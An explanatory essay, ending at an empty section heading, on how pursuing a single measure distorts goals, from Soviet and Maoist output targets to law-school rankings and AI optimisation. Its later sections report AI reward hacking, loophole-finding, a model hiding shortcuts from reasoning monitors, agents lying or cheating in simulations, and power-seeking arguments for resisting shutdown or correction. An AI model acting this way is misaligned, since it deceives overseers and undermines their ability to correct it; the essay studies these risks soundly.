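In 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted their output in tonnes. The same year, Aleksei Larionov, the Communist Party chief of Ryazan province, promised to triple the meat his province delivered to the state, to about 150,000 tonnes. To reach that figure, farms slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, and officials bought meat in other provinces. Larionov received one of the country's highest honours. In 1960, with so few animals left, Ryazan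 delivered only about 30,000 tonnes, well below its level before the campaign. Larionov died that autumn, reportedly by suicide.

Most Soviet managers were more cautious. In interviews in the 1950s, former managers told the economist Joseph Berliner that they had hidden how much their plants could produce. Suppose a plant has a target of 100 tonnes and could make 120. A manager who makes 120 earns a bonus once and then faces a target of 120. If he makes 103, he earns a slightly smaller bonus every year. So an economy that rewarded output above everything else produced less than it could have. In 1965 the government replaced gross output with sales and profit as the main targets, partly to stop factories from making goods that nobody would buy.

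### Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward

False harvest figures did far more damage in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country within a few years, and local officials competed to report implausibly large harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how the claims grew. In June a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to 15 tonnes per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, whereas Chinese rice farms today average about seven.

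All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues have figures exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13%, and Shandong reported about four times what it had grown. The leaders in Beijing knew that the figures were partly made up. Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for this when he told Mao to expect 425 million tons, or 375 million at worst, but the real harvest was about 200 million.

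The government then planned as if the imaginary grain existed. It cut the area sown by about a tenth in 1959, moved farm workers into industry, and exported a net 4.16 million tons of grain, the most in any year of the 1950s or 1960s. The harvest fell by 15% that year, but the state took more grain from the villages than before. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million deaths in the famine.

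Fan and colleagues use grain shipments to try to work out who knew about the famine. Provincial officials could sell grain back to hungry villages, and by 1959 at the latest they were doing so more in the worst-hit provinces. Beijing decided how much grain left each province, and its decisions didn't favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government didn't. But shipments alone can't show whether the central government didn't know or didn't want to know. In 1959 Mao had purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign and its false reports, which showed everyone else that they could be punished for honesty.

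Meng and colleagues put more weight on how the state collected grain. They calculate that the whole countryside kept almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass deaths, so the question is why some places had so little. The state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose two districts each need 50 units of food. One expects to harvest 100 and owes 45, and the other expects to harvest 60 and owes 5, so each plans to keep 55. If both harvests fall by a fifth and the quotas stay the same, the richer district keeps 35 and the poorer one 43. During the famine, death rates were higher in the more productive regions. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32% to 43% of the deaths.

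Fan and colleagues reply that quotas had not always been so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million to 1.5 million tons and sent the province grain. They think quotas stopped adjusting in 1959 because Beijing believed the harvest was good. In both explanations, the state took grain from people based on a figure for a harvest that didn't exist.

Ambition's role in the seizures is harder to establish. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) attributed about 17% of the excess death rate to officials' political rank, but the editors of the American Political Science Review, which published it, warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that possible errors made the core findings unreliable. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) tested the idea again by comparing officials just above and below the line for full membership of the party's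 Central Committee, and again found a difference in how much grain they took.

The famine policies ended after Mao got information from outside the official reports. In late 1960 he sent colleagues to the regions and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his native Hunan in early 1961. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Beijing could have been warned two years earlier by soaring grain prices or newspaper reports, but the state had closed the grain markets and controlled the newspapers.

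### Promotion by local growth

Many economists came to believe that China found a much better target after Mao's death. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied the top leaders of Chinese provinces from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose economies did well were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. On this view, China grew quickly in part because officials competed in a tournament scored by GDP.

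Later work has badly weakened that finding. Su and Tao's *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024) reports that an earlier team including Tao could not reproduce it after correcting errors in the data. In their study of provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020, growth did not improve a leader's chances of promotion, but having worked closely with one of the country's top leaders did. Wiebe's *Essays in Chinese political economy* found no sign that leaders of prefectures, one level below provinces, won promotion through growth. His *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) re-examined the main papers that had found such a link and reported that their results came from data errors or disappeared after reasonable changes to the method.

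Even if growth earned few promotions, some mayors acted as though it would help them get promoted. *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (Zeng and Zhou, 2023) compares mayors young enough to be promoted with those just past 57, the age after which they can't normally move up. Between 2003 and 2013, the younger mayors reported growth 3.4 percentage points higher. But their cities looked no brighter at night from space, used no more electricity and gained no more new firms, so the extra growth existed only in the reported figures. The gap vanished after 2013, when the party gave growth less weight in promotions and began to give more to pollution and government debt. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that his province had inflated its GDP and tax revenue by at least 20% between 2011 and 2014.

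Zeng and Zhou found that mayors who reported high growth were promoted more often, which conflicts with Wiebe's result. *The Limits of Meritocracy*, by Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, found a similar pattern for the one-child policy. Mayors' own reports of their success predicted promotion, but a measure they couldn't manipulate did not. The dispute over promotions remains open, but none of these studies supports the popular picture of Chinese officials rising by single-mindedly maximising growth. The national statistics office calculates national GDP separately, so the faked local figures don't mean that China's growth was imaginary.

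False reports had opposite effects in the two periods. In 1959 the state seized grain based on them, and people starved. The mayors' false reports misled their superiors, but also spared cities any damage from a frantic effort to produce three more points of growth.

### Law schools and their rank

The *U.S. News & World Report* ranking changed what American law schools did, even though no official could punish a school for its rank. The ranking depended heavily on new students' grades and admission test scores and on how many graduates found work. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years studying its effects.

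Before the ranking, some law schools trained corporate lawyers, others concentrated on research, and others served poor communities nearby. According to Espeland and Sauder's account, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen reports it, a school that kept an unusual mission after the ranking began fell in it and lost donations and applicants, and most such schools gave up their missions. *Rating the Rankings* (2009) describes schools spending heavily to improve their numbers whether or not the spending had any educational merit. Sauder told the Obermann Center (2013) that a drop of four places is statistical variation, though students and donors don't realise it.

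Some schools cheated. In 2012 the American Bar Association fined the University of Illinois's law school $250,000 for publishing false grades and test scores. Others used legal tricks, such as counting a graduate with a job in a beauty salon as employed. The magazine and the bar association tightened the rules, and schools looked for new loopholes. Sauder called this "a continual game" in an interview reproduced in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016).

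Yale and Harvard announced in November 2022 that they would stop supplying data to the magazine, and dozens of schools followed. The magazine changed its formula and kept ranking all of them from public information. A school that could lose a tenth of its applicants by dropping ten places can't ignore its rank the way a famous school can.

### When the number becomes the value

The deans mostly did what the incentives pushed them to do. If the ranking had disappeared, many would presumably have gone back to their old missions. Nguyen thinks something deeper happened to the students. Instead of asking what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, most of them seemed to assume that the aim was to attend the highest-ranked school that would take them. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, uses this as his main example of the process he named. Value capture has three parts:

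1. A person or group has values that are rich and subtle, or is still forming them.
2. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, usually a number.
3. The simplified version comes to dominate their decisions, and they adopt it as it stands, without adapting it to their own circumstances.

Someone who games a target to earn a bonus still has her old values, so her employer can fix the problem by changing the bonus. That won't work on someone whose values have been captured, because she will chase the number even without a bonus. Nguyen's example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators attached no reward to it and published it with a long warning that it was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the warning and worked hard to climb the ranking.

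A person can use a proxy without being captured by it. A man who wants to feel healthier might count his steps for three months, then ask whether he feels better, and stop counting if he doesn't. He is captured if he keeps going while his knees hurt. Nguyen also describes a form of capture that is hard to notice in oneself. A scholar may sincerely say she cares about truth, but judge each of her papers by how often others cite it.

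Nguyen argues that such numbers are appealing because they are useful to large institutions. He uses the historian Theodore Porter's example of the hide, an old English unit equal to the amount of land that could support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so only locals could measure it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a clerk who has never seen the land can add acres up. People who don't know the land can use the acre precisely because it leaves out what matters most to the family, which is whether the land can support them. Grades have the same advantage over a teacher's written comments.

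Numbers also make life easier for the people who adopt them, who always know how they are doing and can justify their choices to strangers without explaining their tastes. Nguyen thinks a better metric wouldn't solve the problem, because any metric that works across a large institution has to be hard to adjust locally. In *The Score* (2026) he groups the features of such systems under four headings: rules, scale, parts and control. He also asks why scores feel liberating in games. According to Publishers Weekly, his answer is that a game's scoring gives players room to solve problems creatively, while an institution's scoring makes policy rigid and distorts values. Players can also put the game away afterwards.

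The board-game critic W. Eric Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that Nguyen often confuses games with other things, and notes that Nguyen admits to having no great answer to the question in the book's subtitle, how to stop playing somebody else's game. It is also hard to tell how many students' values were captured, because a student who wants a high rank because employers want it looks much the same in an online forum as one whose values have changed. Rankings also help people with no lawyers in the family, who had little access to the informal knowledge people relied on before. Nguyen accepts that the trade is sometimes worth making, and wants a shared, precise target for carbon emissions or vaccination. He proposes "value federalism", in which people pursue some values at a large scale and keep others local or personal.

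### Making a society measurable

A state can also change the world to fit its measurements. The political scientist James C. Scott argued this in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), beginning with German forests. Foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield. Natural forests were too varied to count easily, so the foresters cleared them and planted a single species in straight rows. The trees now matched the foresters' tables, and the first generation grew very well. By the second generation, the soil had deteriorated and spruce yields fell by 20% to 30%. Villagers had also lost fodder, firewood and medicinal plants, which the tables had never included.

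Scott called this legibility. A state simplifies what it governs so that officials can see and manage it from a distance. States gave people fixed surnames to tax and conscript them, and replaced shared rights to land with one registered owner per plot. France taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which was a sensible way to estimate their size from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, so families had less light and air, although nobody had chosen that as a policy.

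Scott acknowledged that legibility has benefits. A health service, for example, can't vaccinate children it doesn't know about. But he thought the worst disasters needed three more things: planners who were very confident they could redesign society scientifically, a state willing to force the design on people, and a public too weak to resist. The Great Leap Forward had all three. None was present when American law schools were ranked, and although the schools lost much of their variety, they could still withdraw from the ranking.

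AI could reduce the need for crude categories, because software can read written comments about a million pupils where a ministry once needed grades. But the ministry might still want a score to compare schools. If the software turns the comments into one, teachers will learn to write comments that score well.

### Are corporations already maximisers?

Some writers think a single measure took over long ago. *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay, compares companies to an imagined AI whose goal is close to, but not the same as, human welfare. While the AI is weak, it has to please people to reach its goal. Once it is strong enough, it stops pleasing them. The essay suggests that the pursuit of profit likewise improved people's lives for a long time, through new and better products, until companies became powerful enough to reshape politics and the planet instead.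 The writer calls these thoughts hastily thrown together and adds "about a million caveats".

The law doesn't generally oblige companies to maximise profit, though people who make this comparison often say it does. The US Supreme Court noted in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) that modern corporate law doesn't require companies to put profit above everything else. Under the business judgment rule, American courts rarely second-guess directors who act honestly and with care, so a board that pays high wages or turns down an unethical contract can nearly always say that this serves the company in the long run.

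Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation still can't ignore shareholders. The founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist said openly that they wanted to protect its community spirit rather than its financial value. In 2010, a Delaware judge struck down their defence against eBay, a minority shareholder. The law therefore encourages companies to pursue profit but leaves them a great deal of discretion.

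People in companies use that room to pursue their own aims. An engineer may take pride in her brakes, a manager may want to be home by six, and a chief executive may want to be admired. In 2014 the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes, giving up about $2 billion a year in sales. It may have expected to profit from looking like a health-care company, but that was uncertain, and the aim of maximising profit would not have settled the question by itself.

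Competition is a better argument for the analogy, because the companies that earn the most tend to survive and grow even if nobody in them cares only about profit. But this selection is slow and imprecise. The economist Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. A gap that wide could not last if competition quickly removed every company that fell short of the maximum.

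The analogy is accurate in that an organisation can do harm that none of its members wants, and strong companies lobby to weaken the rules that bind them. But it doesn't accurately describe how companies make decisions. A maximiser would sell the worse brake pads for an extra $10,000, while somebody at a real bicycle firm might refuse to fit them.

### Which limits would survive automation?

That mechanic is one of several things that have kept measures from taking over completely. People also lied about the figures, held something back, or left, and rulers eventually noticed the damage. AI would affect each of these checks differently.

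Lying about the harvest would be harder if satellites and sensors did the counting. Zeng and Zhou exposed the mayors with pictures of city lights, and a similar check on China's fields in 1958 could have saved millions of lives if Mao had believed it. But better counting would also expose the reserves that people hide for good reasons. A system that tracked every sack of grain could have found the grain that provincial officials were selling back to the villages. Sensors would not help much if an AI agent both did the work and wrote the report, because agents can lie too. In Andon Labs' simulation, one lied about a refund.

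Quiet resistance depends on who carries out the order. The provincial officials reported record harvests to Beijing but still fed some of the hungry. An AI agent in their place might do the same if its developers had trained it to put lives ahead of quotas. An agent trained only to meet the quota would have no reason to hold back grain, and every province would be running the same software.

People and institutions can escape a measure only if they have an alternative. Yale could do without *U.S. News*, but Chinese peasants couldn't legally move to another district or buy grain on a market. Automation could leave such alternatives in place or remove them. A school that dislikes one AI grading system can switch to another if several exist and employers accept them all. If every university and employer relied on the same score, anyone who refused it would have to give up on a career.

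People's other values would survive in families and friendships whatever happened at work. They would have less effect on companies with hardly any human staff, unless owners or customers insisted on them. Nguyen's account also suggests that people who have grown up with a score may stop noticing what it leaves out. A teacher who remembers teaching without test scores can describe the difference to a colleague, but thirty years after the software took over, there might be nobody left on the staff who remembers.

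Some kinds of damage would still be hard for rulers to miss. Statistics can't hide a famine forever, because hungry people die or rebel. Slower losses, such as pupils who pass every test but understand less each year, might never force anyone to look. Even during the famine under Mao, the leaders had to go around their own reporting system to learn the truth. Mao's bodyguards could do this for him because they had grown up in villages and knew what a normal harvest looked like. A government that had left farming and its statistics to software for a generation might have no one who knew enough to check.

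## Does stronger optimisation of one measure do more harm?

The officials and deans who tried to raise figures had limited time and other concerns. An AI agent could compare thousands of ways to raise a figure and choose the one that raises it most. Whether this does more harm than a weaker effort depends on why the figure differs from the goal. Sometimes a harder search still helps people, though less than the figure indicates. In other cases it helps for a while and then makes them worse off.

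### Two laws from the 1970s

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, argued that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it to control the economy. This later happened in Britain. Inflation and the money supply had tended to rise together, so in the early 1980s ministers tried to bring inflation down by setting targets for the money supply. Inflation fell, but the money supply grew faster than the targets allowed. The familiar short version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

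The American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at about the same time. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities that can break down even if nobody cheats, while Campbell was concerned with people who gain from a higher number, like the Chinese officials who reported impossible harvests.

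### Four ways a measure fails

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also explains. The economic examples in this section are new.

- *Regressional*: the measure is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score also picks luck. The investment fund with last year's best return was probably lucky as well as skilful, and will tend to do less well this year.
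- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Longer shifts raise a factory's output until the workers are so tired that they ruin the goods.
- *Causal*: the measure and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Successful firms often have grand offices, but a failing firm won't recover by building one.
- *Adversarial*: somebody who benefits from a high score manipulates it. A borrower learns how the bank calculates credit scores and raises hers without becoming any more likely to repay.

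*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional kind is the easiest to deal with, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount it. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate, because a measure may look reliable in every test until a stronger system pushes it into a range nobody has seen.

### What the measure leaves out

A measure can also be perfectly accurate and still do harm because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about an agent that improves the world according to a measure covering only some of the things people value.

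Suppose a society has 100 units of resources to divide among output, leisure, clean air and political voice, and its welfare is

W = ln(output) + ln(leisure) + ln(clean air) + ln(political voice)

With logarithms, an extra unit is worth most where people have least. The agent's only job is to raise output.

| Output | Leisure | Clean air | Political voice | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 12.5 |
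| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 12.9 |
| 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 97 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.3 |

At first, welfare rises, so anyone judging the agent by its early results would conclude that it worked well. Once the split is equal, welfare starts to fall, because each further gain in output is worth less than the other goods people lose. In the last step, output grows by less than 3% while people lose 90% of everything else. As the neglected goods approach zero, welfare falls without limit.

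The theorem depends on several assumptions:

1. People want more of every good, and the measure omits at least one.
2. The goods share a limit, so at some point more of one means less of another.
3. Lopsided outcomes eventually become bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell put this in terms of compact sets. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than any level of welfare one cares to name. Diminishing value of each good is one way to get this.
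4. At least one neglected good can fall very low.
5. The agent keeps raising the same measure as far as it can go.

Under these assumptions, an agent that keeps raising any incomplete measure will eventually lower people's welfare below any chosen level, whatever method it uses. Without the third assumption, this outcome is not guaranteed.

Real economies don't fully fit some of these assumptions. Growth, for instance, raises the shared limit. If the society kept the 97/1/1/1 split but became eight times as rich, people would be about as well off as they were with an equal split of 100. The uneven split would have cancelled the benefit of all that growth, but the result would not be a catastrophe. Laws can also set minimums. If courts guaranteed at least ten units of each neglected good, the outcome could be no worse than the one in the third row.

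In a human economy, output depends on some of the other things people value. A factory owner who cares only about output still needs workers who can breathe and sleep, so her measure indirectly covers their health. A fully automated factory doesn't need workers, so the same measure would leave out more of what people value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to an imaginary website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. They can easily measure revenue but can barely measure community well-being, so they optimise revenue and engagement quality. Total value rises, levels off and then falls whichever two of the four they optimise, so choosing a better pair wouldn't solve the problem. The calculation doesn't show how much harm real sites do.

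Economists have long studied the same difficulty in employment, where no contract can list everything an employer wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that human workers fill the gaps by weighing the consequences of doing things their community considers wrong. A courier who earns a fee for each parcel doesn't normally drive across people's gardens, even though no clause forbids it, and an AI courier would need the same restraint.

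### When the highest scores are mistakes

Noise causes a different problem from neglect. Suppose an investor scores proposals by forecast profit, and each score is the proposal's true value V plus an error X. If V and X are independent, normally distributed around zero and equally variable, then

E[V | score = s] = s/2

A proposal that scores 6 is worth 3 on average, and one that scores 8 is worth 4. The investor should expect to get less than the score suggests, but she should still choose the highest-scoring proposal she can find.

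That changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the error is heavy-tailed enough compared with the true values, then as the threshold gets stricter, the proposals that pass eventually become worth no more on average than proposals picked at random.

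The table compares two investors, each with a million proposals whose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The first investor's forecasts have the normally distributed error just described. The second investor's forecasts are perfect for 999 proposals in every thousand, but a fault in the data adds 20 to the score of the remaining one.

| Accept only scores above | Average true value with normal error | Average true value with rare huge errors |
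|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second investor has the better measure as long as she isn't too choosy. Above 4, only about 32 of the roughly 1,030 proposals that pass are really good, and the rest are faults. (Because every fault here is the same size, a threshold well above 20 would start to select for value again. A true heavy tail has errors of every size, so there is no such escape.)

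*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the measure's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. In that case, beyond some point, a higher score would indicate a worse proposal.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate an AI's answer. Developers use them to train language models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors were too. That is mildly reassuring about two fairly small models from before 2025, but we can infer little from it about an agent scored on a company's profit, where one fraud or accounting error can outweigh years of ordinary trading. The theorems about selection also assume that error and value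 are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue in practice.

### Why different aims can lead to the same means

So far the agent has done harm by neglecting things or being fooled. It might also act against the people trying to correct it, even if its measure has nothing to do with power. An agent that sells bicycles and one that looks for a malaria vaccine could both use money, to buy warehouses or laboratories, and neither can do its job once somebody switches it off. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the way some of the same means are useful for very different aims.

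Correction can look like a loss in the same way. Suppose the bicycle firm's owner wants to change her agent's aim from sales to safety, and the agent expects to sell 1,000 bicycles if she leaves its aim alone and 900 if she changes it. An agent that cared only about sales would have a reason to prevent the change, unless preventing it would lose more than 100 sales.

Turner and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and 18 of them put an outcome other than shutdown first. If every ranking is equally likely, the agent has a 75% chance of preferring to keep running, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

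Turner and colleagues prove a more general version for agents that always choose optimally in simple model worlds. If one action leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus some more, it is the better action for most possible goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), accordingly defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

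*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) points out that this result is about most aims and guarantees nothing about any particular agent. Developers don't choose an AI's aims at random. If they succeed in training an agent to put shutdown first when its owner asks for it, they have picked one of the six rankings with shutdown first, and the other 18 don't matter. The theorems also assume perfect choices, which no real system makes.

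An agent that keeps its options open won't necessarily try to take over. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that AI agents may well seek power in Turner's sense, but argues that this doesn't show they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The bicycle agent might want no more than a flexible lease and some cash in the bank.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the worry more support. It shows that power is a convergent aim in a precise sense, but also that no convergent aim can rank every pair of options. If an agent must choose between $50,000 and a good reputation with suppliers, the theory may not predict its choice. The prediction is more reliable when an agent could get absolute or nearly absolute power, because that would serve almost any aim better than the alternatives would. So the argument is weak for an AI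 that runs a shop, but stronger for one that runs a company able to overpower its government.

### What trained models do

Researchers can test some of these ideas on language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. The model tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend, as a pupil might get a high mark by finding the answer sheet.

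Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against an imperfect reward model and judged the results with a stronger one that stood in for people's real preferences. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, they found that enough optimisation could lower the score the stronger model gave. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern, in which high reward goes with real quality early in training but can stop doing so later. The first table shows the same rise and fall, though here a flawed measure may be as much to blame as an omission.

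Gao and colleagues also warned against extrapolating their results. Their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a measure deliberately, so the experiments didn't cover adversarial failure.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used more capable models and targets closer to those an AI-run company would face. They built 72 simulated systems of rules in areas such as finance, health care and immigration. For 32 of these systems, they took real regulations in which people had once found loopholes and removed the later amendments that closed those loopholes. They then trained a model to score well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the missing amendments, and 91% of the strategies it found matched a loophole that regulators had closed.

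Liu and colleagues closed each loophole as the model found it, but the model kept finding subtler ones. The set-up encouraged this, because a strategy earned its full reward only if it beat the previous record. The model may also have read about some of the loopholes in news reports and forums. Another AI model ran the simulation, so nobody knows how many of the strategies would survive a real lawyer's scrutiny. Still, a regulation resembles a reward in that it counts certain things and only partly expresses what its drafters wanted.

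An accident at Google provides some of the clearest evidence of what happens when a measure becomes a target. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to catch reward hacking. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results. Open discussion of shortcuts, counted by the words the model used, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

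If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model left out of its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned therefore fell from 89 to about 80, so the model would have seemed to be getting more honest to someone reading only its reasoning.

The run was not part of any model that Google released, and one run is a small sample. But in a comparable Google run without the penalty on reasoning, the discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

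### Are today's models maximisers?

The main objection to applying the theorems is that they describe agents with a single measure, unlike present-day models. A language model first learns from human writing, which contains people's scruples as well as their ambitions. Developers then train it to be helpful, honest and willing to refuse. The reward shapes the model's habits but needn't become its goal, just as a student can learn good habits by studying for exams without making high marks her goal in life.

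The refusals in the PowerBench test are some evidence for this. Dragan and Popa also report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. A model with many values that sometimes cheats is a problem, but it is very different from the agent in the neglect theorem's fifth assumption, which raises one measure as far as it can go.

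One reply is that owners can push a model toward that assumption. In Vending-Bench, some models cheated customers and competitors when told to do whatever it takes. If such instructions bring in more money, competition will spread them, regardless of how the model would behave without them. Companies can also use the results of real work to train the next model, and Liu and colleagues warn that this could reinforce any loopholes that proved profitable.

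A company can also act like a maximiser when its AI does not. An owner could ask a well-behaved model for 1,000 business plans and adopt the one with the highest forecast profit. No single plan comes from an AI trying to maximise profit, but the selection has much the same effect. Liu and colleagues tried something like this for comparison, giving an untrained model the same number of attempts in a single pass. Together, the attempts covered 54% of the historical loopholes, against 61% with training. The untrained model could already find most of the loopholes, and an owner would only have had to pick them out.

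The objection refutes the claim that a capable AI must be a maximiser. The reply shows that owners could build something close to a maximiser out of models that aren't maximisers, but not that they will. Ordinary firms can be quite inefficient and still survive competition, and a company that cheats may lose customers or end up in court. The pressure is probably strongest where cheating is profitable and hard to see, and outsiders would also find it hardest to collect evidence there.

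### Optimising less

If the harm comes from pushing a measure too far, one remedy is to stop sooner, most simply by capping the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the kind of catastrophe they describe. The second investor could treat all proposals scoring above 2 as equally good and choose among them at random. Her choices would be worth 2.3 on average, and she would not favour the faulty proposals over the others above the cap.

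The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a more general method called quantilisation in 2016. The agent starts from a range of actions a person might ordinarily take, ranks them by the measure, and picks at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of why this could help. A system gives one of two reasonable answers 98% of the time and a bad answer 2% of the time, but the bad answer has the highest score. A maximiser would give the bad answer every time, while a system that picked from the top 10% would give it 20% of the time, because it makes up two of those ten percentage points.

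Twenty per cent is still ten times the original rate, and small risks add up. If one ordinary business decision in a million is catastrophic, an agent that picks from the top 1% could raise this to one in 10,000. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 decisions a year would have an almost 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the year. The method also relies on ordinary human behaviour being safe, so it can't correct an ordinary practice that is already harmful.

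As a related safeguard, developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail if errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer with an enormous score. One answer in a million that scored a billion would add 1,000 to the average while hardly changing the model's behaviour. They searched one reward model for such answers and found that this strategy would not have worked there.

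Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest optimising in short steps and letting people change the measure between them. In the version with the best guarantee, each step may change only the goods that people currently need most and least. Starting from 70/10/10/10, the agent first balances output against leisure, which gives 40/40/10/10 and raises welfare from 11.2 to 12.0. Balancing output against clean air then raises it to 12.4, and balancing leisure against political voice restores the equal split and raises it to 12.9.

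The agent never has the full measure, but people have to know which good they are shortest of, and the agent must be able to leave the rest untouched. Leaving the rest untouched would be very difficult in an economy, where almost everything affects clean air. The agent also mustn't change the world faster than people can respond, or stop them from changing the measure. The argument about power matters most for this last condition, because an agent optimising the current measure would have a reason to resist a new one.

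All these limits cost the owner something, though perhaps not much. The bicycle firm would give up only 0.5% of its profit by buying the safer brake pads. A single company might accept that loss for the sake of its reputation. The loss would hardly matter to any company if its competitors all had to accept it too, but making them do so would take a regulator or an agreement.

### Measuring more things

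Adding measures helps, but only partly. If the society counts leisure as well as output, the agent might end up at 49/49/1/1, with welfare of 7.8 instead of 4.6, but clean air and political voice stay at 1. The theorem applies to any incomplete list of measures, however long.

How people combine the measures also matters. If the agent maximises output plus leisure, with a unit of each counting equally, it can abandon leisure as soon as output becomes slightly easier to produce. Setting a minimum for each good prevents this, as does a formula like the logarithms above, in which each further unit lost of a good lowers the total by more than the last. But somebody has to choose the minimums, and people who value clean air and leisure differently won't agree on them.

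Extra measures can also make cheating harder, as long as they don't all come from the same source. If a firm reports its own sales, customer satisfaction and accident rate, all three figures depend on the firm's honesty. It would be harder to fake both customer interviews and hospital records.

Some of these measures should never become targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends judging a finished system by human ratings that were not used in its training. In the Google run, for example, the model's written reasoning stopped being a useful warning once training began to penalise it.

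Another option is to optimise a model's instructions, which people can read, instead of the model itself. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, used software to rewrite a model's instructions until it scored better. The rewritten instructions described the shortcuts in plain language. When they deleted those passages, the model behaved better and kept the legitimate improvements. An owner could do the same with her managing agent if she read its instructions and was willing to give up whatever the shortcuts had earned her.

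## What could keep people able to check and correct such systems?

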